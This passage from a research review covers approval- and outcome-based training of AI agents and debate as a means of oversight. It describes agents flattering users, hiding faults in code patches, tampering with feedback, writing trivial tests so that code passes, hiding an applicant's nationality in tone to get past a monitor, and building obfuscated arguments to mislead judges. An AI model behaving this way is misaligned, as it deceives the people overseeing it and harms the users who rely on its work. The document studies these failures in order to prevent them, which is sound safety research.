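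Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, used a slower signal, whether people came back to a mental health chatbot called Ash. In simulated conversations, they compared different ways of choosing the best of four possible replies:

| Replies chosen for | Gain in predicted return rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted return alone | 0.78 points |
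| The user's agreement alone | 1.47 points |
| A mixture of 26 signals | 1.54 points |

Choosing whatever the user would agree with produced 95% of the gain that the full mixture did. Users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. So an agent can also score well on a delayed signal through sycophancy. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on the mixture raised the share of users who came back a week later by 2.6 percentage points, and users voiced more insights. The researchers couldn't measure depression symptoms at this scale, so the test doesn't show whether users got better.

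Other systems learn from a decision that the user makes before knowing its consequences. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) rewards an agent for ranking highly the item that the customer went on to buy, whether or not the customer was later glad of it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) show the danger of rewarding only the sale, which is an outcome for the seller but comes before the buyer's outcome is known. When they trained models to win simulated sales, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

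None of these studies repeats the comparison in *RLHS* with real purchases and real regret. They give stronger support to its claim that immediate approval is a poor guide to benefit than to its proposal to collect feedback after the consequences are known.

### How big must the penalty be?

The patch example can show how often faults must come to light for delayed feedback to deter selective reporting. This is a simple illustration and not a result from any of the papers. The agent earns one unit of reward for each approval. A fault in an approved patch shows within the feedback period with probability *q*, and the evaluator then takes back the unit and deducts another *p* units. The agent's expected reward for getting a faulty patch approved is

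(1 − q) × 1 − q × p = 1 − q(1 + p)

An honest report of the fault leads to rejection and a reward of 0, so selective reporting has no advantage when q(1 + p) is at least 1. A penalty of 1 is enough if half of the faults show in time, but it has to be 4 if only a fifth do. Taking back the reward without a further penalty works only if every fault shows in time.

With the lenient test from earlier sections, 30 sound and 30 faulty patches in every 100 win approval. If *q* is 0.2 and *p* is only 1, the agent earns 30 + 30 × 0.6 = 48 units, compared with 30 for full disclosure. Raising *p* to 4 reduces its earnings to 30.

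This assumes that all faults are equally likely to show. An average of 0.2 could also mean that half of the faults show 40% of the time and the rest never do. Of every 100 patches, 35 would then have a fault that never shows. An agent that knew which ones could choose a test that passed 30 of them and failed every other faulty patch. It would earn 60 units, the same as if there were no penalty. Delayed feedback can therefore train an agent to prefer faults that stay hidden.

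A very large penalty makes the agent too cautious when it isn't sure which patches are sound. If q(1 + p) is 2, the agent does best to recommend a patch only when it is at least 50% confident that the patch is sound, which matches the evaluator's own threshold. If q(1 + p) is 10, the agent needs 90% confidence and will hold back many patches that the evaluator would have wanted.

### Harms that nobody notices

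How long to wait depends on how much later consequences matter. *RLHS* proves that when the evaluator sees only the first *N* steps after a conversation, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight each step carries relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, then after 50 steps the error is at most 0.05 out of a possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, it can be as much as 60 out of 100. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the distant future counts for little.

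Some effects take a long time to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user put people in a better mood at first, so a judgment made after one session would have favoured them. Over repeated sessions the benefit shrank, and the chatbots did not improve psychological or social health.

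Waiting doesn't help if the person never connects the harm with the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it had led people into false beliefs or into actions at odds with their values. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted sometimes regretted it at once, and users rated conversations with signs of such actions far below average. But they rated conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs above average. Some of these people had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most still believed the theories. The researchers used software to classify the conversations and couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed any later regret. Even so, it seems that people can suffer bad consequences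 and still approve of the advice that caused them.

### Outcomes the agent can arrange

An agent that acts in the real world may be able to influence the outcome as well as the forecast. A patch could suppress the error messages that would have revealed its fault, or fail only after the feedback period ends. This is one reason some researchers advise developers to base rewards on an evaluator's foresight rather than on outcomes.

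Simulated outcomes are harder to tamper with, because the agent can't act inside the simulation. But a simulation can reveal only what the world model can predict. In the shopping experiments, each product's features came from a table the researchers wrote. No such table exists for a new patch, and a world model that could reliably predict whether the patch would work could grade it directly. Real use can expose a fault that neither the agent nor the evaluator foresaw.

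Human evaluators also have trouble separating the quality of advice from luck. Suppose an agent honestly says that a patch is 90% likely to be sound, and it turns out to be faulty. The advice may have been reasonable, but people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. Unlike luck, this bias doesn't average out over many patches, because it makes failures look like negligence. It would teach the agent to warn against anything risky. Blame is even harder to assign when several systems contribute to a decision. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this problem in a game with more than one AI adviser.

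One remedy is to score the probability the agent stated, using the Brier score described earlier. A forecast of 90% then receives a penalty of 0.81 if the patch fails and 0.01 if it works, so over many patches the agent does best by stating what it believes. But the evaluator sees outcomes only for patches they approved. If the agent talked them out of a sound patch, they would never find out, just as people in the shopping study who didn't buy anything got no further information.

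### When the advice changes the person

The formulas in *RLHS* treat the user's preferences, θ, as fixed. This is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television, but less so for someone who asks an assistant whether to leave their partner or change career, because the advice may alter the standards by which they later judge the result. Their later judgment would then partly reflect the influence it is supposed to check, as with endorsement on reflection.

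According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), this can happen to ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones. If an assistant's flattery makes talking to friends seem like hard work, a user who compares the assistant with their friends a month later may rate it more highly because of the harm it did.

The simulated customers avoided this problem because their requirements were written into their instructions, where no chatbot could change them. A developer could ask users to write down what they want before getting advice, then judge the outcome against what they wrote. This would suit an evaluator who wants working software, but many people ask for advice because they don't yet know what they want.

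## Which approval-based training designs remove the reason to sway the evaluator?

If reward depends on outcomes, an agent has a reason to arrange those outcomes. Researchers have tried to design training so that an agent gains nothing by influencing its evaluator. Some of these designs work well against an agent that alters its score or prepares the evaluator for a later request, but none reliably stops an agent from gaining reward when the text it submits for approval is itself persuasive.

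### Doing what the evaluator would approve of

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how its evaluator would, after careful thought, rate each possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose the patch-writing agent could install a program that clicks "approve" on every patch. An agent trying to collect approvals would install it, but an approval-directed agent would expect the evaluator to rate the installation very badly, and so wouldn't. The later approvals wouldn't count in favour of installing the program, because the agent uses ratings to choose actions and doesn't try to bring about approval.

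Training can blur the difference between choosing actions the evaluator would approve of and causing the evaluator to approve. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) describes a trainable system that usually carries out whatever action its learning algorithm chooses. Occasionally it first sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores the action, and training teaches the system to choose whatever would score highest if reviewed. But because the operator reads the description before scoring, a high score reinforces the action whether the operator approved because the action was good or because the description was persuasive. The system may therefore learn to cause approval.

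Christiano's proposal depends on a condition he calls soundness, which rules out actions that compromise the operator's judgment merely by being looked at. He hopes that other AI systems could rebut a deceptive explanation, but a threat or an attack on the operator's computer might produce an approval before anyone could object. He says it is unclear how well the proposal would work once AI systems are much more intelligent than their users.

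### Asking about one action and taking another

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues developed from Christiano's idea, protects the score from the action the agent takes. In the simpler of their two algorithms, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent's current policy gives each possible action a probability.
2. The agent draws an action to take from these probabilities, and separately draws a second action, the query, from the same probabilities.
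3. It takes the first action and asks the evaluator about the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the approval the agent observes.

The action taken may tamper with the score, but the score goes to the query, which the agent drew independently. The guarantee requires that tampering affect every query equally:

observed approval = δ(s, k) + c

Here δ(s, k) is the evaluator's true approval of query *k* in situation *s*, and *c* is the amount that tampering adds. *c* may depend on what the agent did but not on what the agent asked about.

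Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The evaluator gives the desired action 1 point and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. In ordinary training, the desired action earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Suppose instead that the agent separately draws the action it takes and the action it asks the evaluator to score, with even odds each time. Tampering then adds 5 points on average to the score of either action, so the desired action scores 6 and tampering scores 5. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the average scores would be 10 and 9. The desired action leads by its true margin of 1 point however often the agent tampers.

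Independence within each round isn't always enough. One of Uesato and colleagues' algorithms keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. When the estimates favour tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so over many rounds tampering queries coincide with inflated scores. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to queries the agent rarely asks. The agent favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, but in only 15% of runs without it.

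They also tested decoupling in the simulated 3D world from the first section, where agents collect apples and can move the blocks that store their feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
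| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

Policy gradient and Q-learning are two standard learning algorithms. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. The approval-trained agents moved blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The lowest tampering rate, 6%, matches that of the agent with direct access to the true rewards, and that agent disturbed the blocks only by accident.

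The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector worked almost perfectly on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't need to recognise tampering, so it has no detector to evade.

### When the query is what persuades

A block on the floor can shift all scores equally. A persuasive explanation mainly raises the score of the work it explains. If *m(k)* is the amount by which reading query *k* raises the verdict above the informed one, and δ is now the informed verdict, then

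observed approval = δ(s, k) + c + m(k)

Decoupling cancels *c* but leaves *m(k)*. Suppose a sound patch with a plain description deserves 1 point and gets 1, while a faulty patch deserves 0 but gets 2 because its explanation misleads the evaluator. Training will favour the faulty patch, even if the agent took an unrelated action when the patches were scored.

The guarantee fails even if we count the persuaded verdict as the evaluator's true approval, because Uesato and colleagues also assume that approval is accurate. They accept that assuming equal corruption across queries is too strong for many real settings, and mention "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback on queries about themselves. Persuasive text is harder to deal with, because reading it can sway the evaluator even if the agent never takes the action it describes.

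Decoupling can still help with influence that spreads from one piece of text to others. Suppose an agent flatters its evaluator, who then grades a batch of independently drawn patches more generously. If every grade rises by the same amount, training doesn't reinforce the flattery. But grades usually have a maximum, so a sound patch that already gets full marks can't score higher, while a faulty one can. This narrows the gap between them.

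### Rewarding foresight, one step at a time

Some manipulation takes several steps, and a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval is designed to remove the incentive for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. An ordinary agent can learn such a strategy because training credits each action with the rewards that follow it:

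rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, training credits an action only with

R(s, a) + A(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward and A is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the evaluator expects to help. The evaluator must make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

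Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same kinds of reward at each step and differed only in whether reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

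This is close to the patch example, where the agent chooses a lenient test because it wins more approvals afterwards. If the evaluator grades the choice of test separately, and later approvals don't count towards that grade, this incentive disappears. But the agent can still gain by persuading the evaluator that a lenient test is strict.

In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's though the figures were identical. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's performance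 fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't.

The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released results for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

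Those figures depend on exact approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that does the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval predicted by simple classifiers. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original, and an agent that nearly always fails has little chance to cheat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

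### What one-step approval leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards but does have an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, which can occur in a single answer. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the evaluator scores it can make single-step hacking more likely. This is a problem when the evaluator knows less than the agent and needs the explanation to judge the action.

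How much persuasion MONA prevents depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent could win approval for a bad plan by building trust over ten messages. If the evaluator scores each message separately, training gives the early messages no credit for the approval they make possible. If the evaluator scores the whole conversation as one step, approval of the plan also rewards the trust-building. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. They don't guarantee that this prevents manipulation, since messages that each look helpful could still add up to it by accident.

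MONA can also discourage good actions whose value the evaluator doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that baffled experts, and an evaluator relying on foresight would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems, whose strategies people might not understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

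### Foresight or hindsight?

Hindsight feedback has the opposite strengths:

| What the agent does | Foresight approval of each step | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a faulty patch is sound | Gains if the evaluator believes it | Loses if the fault shows in time |
| Arranges for the fault never to show | Gains nothing from the missing evidence | Gains if nobody notices |

Farquhar and colleagues make this comparison with *RLHS*, the study that trained shopping assistants on simulated outcomes. They argue that foresight, combined with other methods for catching single-step hacks, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

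The evidence comes from a variation on the loan experiment. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision instead of a forecast, and that decision served as approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this pushed the copy towards decisions that scored well. Using a better forecaster can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the evaluator to approve the rewriting without knowing why it would score well.

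But the loan experiment went wrong because its outcome measure rewarded something the designers didn't want. In the shopping experiments, the outcome was whether a television had the feature the customer needed, so the assistant was right to nudge the customer towards a suitable television. The choice between foresight and hindsight therefore depends on whether developers have more reason to distrust the evaluator's forecast or the outcome measure. Hindsight seems better when the customer is hurried and the outcome is a clear fact about a product, while foresight seems safer when an agent can interfere with the tests and logs people use to judge its work.

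### Treating approval as evidence

A further option is to stop treating approval as the goal. Everitt and colleagues describe "direct learning", in which the agent tries to satisfy the user's actual preferences and treats feedback as evidence about what they are. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ | D) ∝ P(D | Θ, S, A) × P(Θ)

Θ stands for the user's preferences, which the model treats as fixed, D for the feedback, S for the situation, and A for what the agent did. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of that feedback from a user with those preferences. Because the likelihood includes A, the agent can account for its own influence on the feedback. If it knows that flattery would have produced approval whatever the user wanted, it learns nothing about the user's preferences from that approval.

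Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that the only reason such an agent may have to influence feedback is to make it more informative about the user's preferences. This requires three assumptions:

- The feedback doesn't directly affect the rest of the world.
- The feedback carries no information about how the world will change.
- The reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself.

The patch example violates the first assumption if approving a patch also installs it. An agent already sure that the evaluator would want a patch could then have a reason to win approval dishonestly, just to get it installed. Violating the second assumption may be less serious. For example, if a rejection reveals that the evaluator knows about a coming server change, the agent may seek verdicts to learn about the server as well as about preferences. The third assumption fails if the user cares about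 the verdict for its own sake, for example because they enjoy giving praise.

Even if all three hold, the agent needs the right likelihood. It can't learn the likelihood from the feedback, because it never observes people's true preferences to compare with what they say. So the designer has to supply a model of human error.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its evaluator wants patches to use a certain paid service. If it asks neutrally, the evaluator gives the right answer 90% of the time. A "yes" then raises the probability to

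(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the agent gives a one-sided sales pitch first, the evaluator says "yes" 90% of the time whatever they want. The probability should stay at

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

An agent that correctly models how the pitch affects the answer learns nothing from that answer, so it prefers the neutral question. An agent whose model leaves out this effect will treat the "yes" as honest and become 69% confident, so it has no reason to avoid the pitch. If it also assumes that enthusiastic answers are more reliable, it may prefer the pitch because it seems to produce better evidence.

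An agent can easily mistake successful persuasion for preference. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human error, assumes that people usually choose what is better for them and are less likely to make a mistake the worse the result would be for them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this model doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. RLHF uses a formula of the same form to turn reward-model scores into choices, so it can lead to the same mistake. An agent that expects too much human error may instead dismiss a real correction as noise. Counterfactual reward functions work without a model of human error, but they need a harmless policy for comparison.

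Direct learning also relies on preferences that the agent can't change, so it doesn't cover a case like Bob's.

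## Why should debate favour the honest side, and when might it not?

None of these training designs reliably stops persuasive text from earning approval, so another approach is to allow persuasion and add an opponent. In a debate, a second agent earns reward by exposing the first agent's false statements and omissions, and the evaluator acts as judge. This should favour the honest side if lies are easier to expose than to defend. Debate can fail when an argument is so long that nobody can find its flaw, or when the judge makes mistakes that the debaters can learn to exploit.

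### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's lie pass. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

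In one of their examples, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, not everything there is to know about both places. But if both agents play well, an unanswered objection is evidence that no good answer exists.

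Neither agent has to defend a false answer, as a lawyer might have to, and both agents may give the same answer. The judge can also penalise a true statement if the opponent shows that it was misleading.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how much such a judge could learn. They model the human as a program that can make only quick checks. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. With one agent's help, it can confirm any solution that is quick to check, such as a completed Sudoku. With two agents who play perfectly, it can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took.

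Suppose, for example, that an agent states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, and how many fall in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The agent then splits that half, and so on. After 100 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This works only if the opponent always knows which half is wrong, so the proof assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power.

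### Reporting the omitted test

In the patch example, the judge approves 30 sound and 30 faulty patches in every 100 under the lenient test. Debate adds an opponent that knows every fault and is rewarded when the judge rejects a patch. If a patch is faulty, the opponent can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can try it. If the patch is sound, no such input exists, and the judge would find that any input the opponent named didn't make it fail. The judge therefore approves only the 30 sound patches. Unlike the sceptical evaluator in a disclosure game, this judge doesn't have to notice what the agent left out, because the opponent is rewarded for pointing it out.

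A weaker opponent may not help at all. If it can find the fault in a share *s* of the 70 faulty patches, it misses 70(1 − *s*), and the agent can still get up to 30 of those approved:

faulty patches approved = min(30, 70(1 − s))

An opponent that finds half of the faults misses 35, so the agent can choose a more lenient test and still win approval for 30 faulty patches. The opponent helps only if it finds more than four-sevenths of the faults. If it finds 90%, the judge approves 7 faulty patches. This assumes the judge knows how often the opponent finds a fault, and a judge who overestimates this rate will do worse.

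The rules also have to let the opponent object to an omission. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that if the opponent must dispute one of the agent's claims, the agent can mislead with claims that are each true but together give a false impression. "The patch passed its test" could be one of those claims. Their solution is to let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer.

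### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found no solution to a second problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

To build such an argument, the debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They use this claim to support the answer, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains false claims, but even the debater doesn't know which they are.

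In an example from mathematics, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But the opponent may be unable to say which, because finding the factors can take an impractical amount of computing. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. They found the physics arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

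The honest opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Spot checks don't help much, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 1% of the time. A judge who trusts long arguments will accept bad ones, but distrusting them would mean rejecting good ones. Similarly, an opponent that has seen thousands of patches might recognise that a large one is probably faulty without being able to name an input that breaks it.

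### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the agent write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the opponent reads all the steps and points to one it thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

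People often disagree, so in another version the agent predicts what share of people would accept each step. Suppose it is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because it expects three-quarters of people to see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the agent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

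This guarantee requires that small changes in people's judgments don't greatly change the final answer. The number of judgments needed is fixed, but it can be very large. Even if the final answer changes by no more than the judgments do, the published formula requires about 20 million samples to settle one objection. Better constants may be possible, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

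A more basic limitation is the length of the explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. For a patch, that version would have to explain how and why every part of the code works.

### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job than finding the flaw:

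1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
4. At the last level, a person judges the claim that remains. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction it said, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

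The prover can also gain along the way if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next.

Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator has cast doubt on the argument without identifying the false claim.

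A dishonest estimator could use the same method against a sound argument, by understating each probability slightly. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of changing from true to false or the reverse, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

and the argument is more stable the smaller ρ is. When a conclusion needs all ten claims, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that it depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two-thirds found that the drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

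An honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts. The researchers corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the original theorem.

The drawback is that correct but fragile arguments lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when each step rests on imprecise human judgment, and suggest having computers check mathematical proofs instead. For software, they suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test.

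*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler version. The opponent wins at once if it shows that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise it picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. If the original claim is false, this catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, so catching the lie may take thousands of debates. But if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, an exhaustive check would cover about 9.5 billion claims.

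In this version, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. So better rules alone won't make fragile arguments easy to check.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. Its main result is that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

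The reason is that one debater can write down the result of every step in a computation, and the other can point to a wrong one. The judge reads which step it is, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a computation with *m* steps, this takes at most

log₂(m) + 3

bits, or about 43 for a trillion steps. For a question a million bits long, the paper gives a figure of around 20, which is close to the minimum if every bit matters.

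This is good news about reading time, but the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address obfuscated arguments. It also measures the number of bits read rather than the effort each one takes, and a single bit might record whether a contract is fair, which could take a person all day to decide.

### When the judge is predictably wrong

These guarantees also assume that the judge doesn't make systematic errors that debaters can learn to exploit. Asking repeatedly can correct random errors. If judges are right 90% of the time on every question, a majority of many independent answers will almost always be right. But if judges always trust well-documented code, they will accept flawed code that is well documented no matter how many times they are asked.

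Even rare errors of this kind can matter, because the debaters influence which question the judge ends up answering. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of questions, but debaters who know which ones can steer many debates towards them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. According to the paper's accompanying post, debate also has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, ten tests by the same agent may share a blind spot.

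Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. The opponent can point out the bias, but the judge still has to accept the correction. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving describe systematic error as a weak point of debate and discuss changes that might partly protect against it.

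### From winning debates to being honest

Even a perfect judge wouldn't guarantee an honest model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case for debate, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As Holland, Zhu and Xue note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), such cases connect success in debate to honesty only under further assumptions about training and deployment. The protocols themselves suggest what some of these must be:

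- Training has to reach and keep a good strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.
- The agents have to explore widely enough to find the important lies and objections. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater to find flaws while the other stays fixed.
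- The debaters have to be well matched, because a much stronger liar could win. Using the same model for both sides helps.
- Honesty has to continue after training. Developers may then stop using human judges, or skip the debate and use only the agent's answer.
- The setting has to tolerate some mistakes. Prover-estimator training, for instance, allows wrong answers to a small share of questions, which is too many if one bad patch could be disastrous.

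### Are the winners legitimate?

Debate uses a procedure, rather than a definition, to decide whether influence is legitimate. If an agent changes the judge's mind and its opponent can't change it back, the influence is presumed legitimate. Irving and colleagues chose competition partly because they had no definition of honesty to reward directly. If both agents were rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on a lie.

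This presumption seems reasonable for many patches. The opponent gives the evaluator a source other than the agent for the information it lacks, and the judge can test the opponent's claims. But this depends on the opponent finding most faults and the judge having no exploitable biases. Losing is weaker evidence of tampering, since an honest agent can lose because its argument is fragile.

The presumption is harder to defend when an agent may have changed what the judge wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy videos. Two debaters could settle whether the theories are true, but there may be no final fact the judge can check to decide whether Bob's new tastes should count. The debater who appeals more to those tastes may then win.

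A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge in ways that nobody has tested. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An agent can prove that it is, using only true evidence, but choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also blame the people who maintained it. An opponent rewarded only for winning the argument about safety has no reason to challenge that hint.

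## What have experiments with debate found?

Debate has helped judges most when the debaters had something the judge lacked and the judge checked what they said. In one large experiment, debate made human judges more accurate, though presentation still sways them. AI judges have become more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. When the training reward comes from debate, an AI judge can stay reliable for longer than when the reward comes from one-sided approval, provided developers restrain the critic.

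In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges in this setup chose the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges were right 76% of the time after hearing persuasive debaters, compared with 54% without a debate. But *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

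Consultancy was also a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

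Participants chose which statement they believed, once before the debate and once after. About half started with the wrong general view of the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

| Who decided | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
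| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
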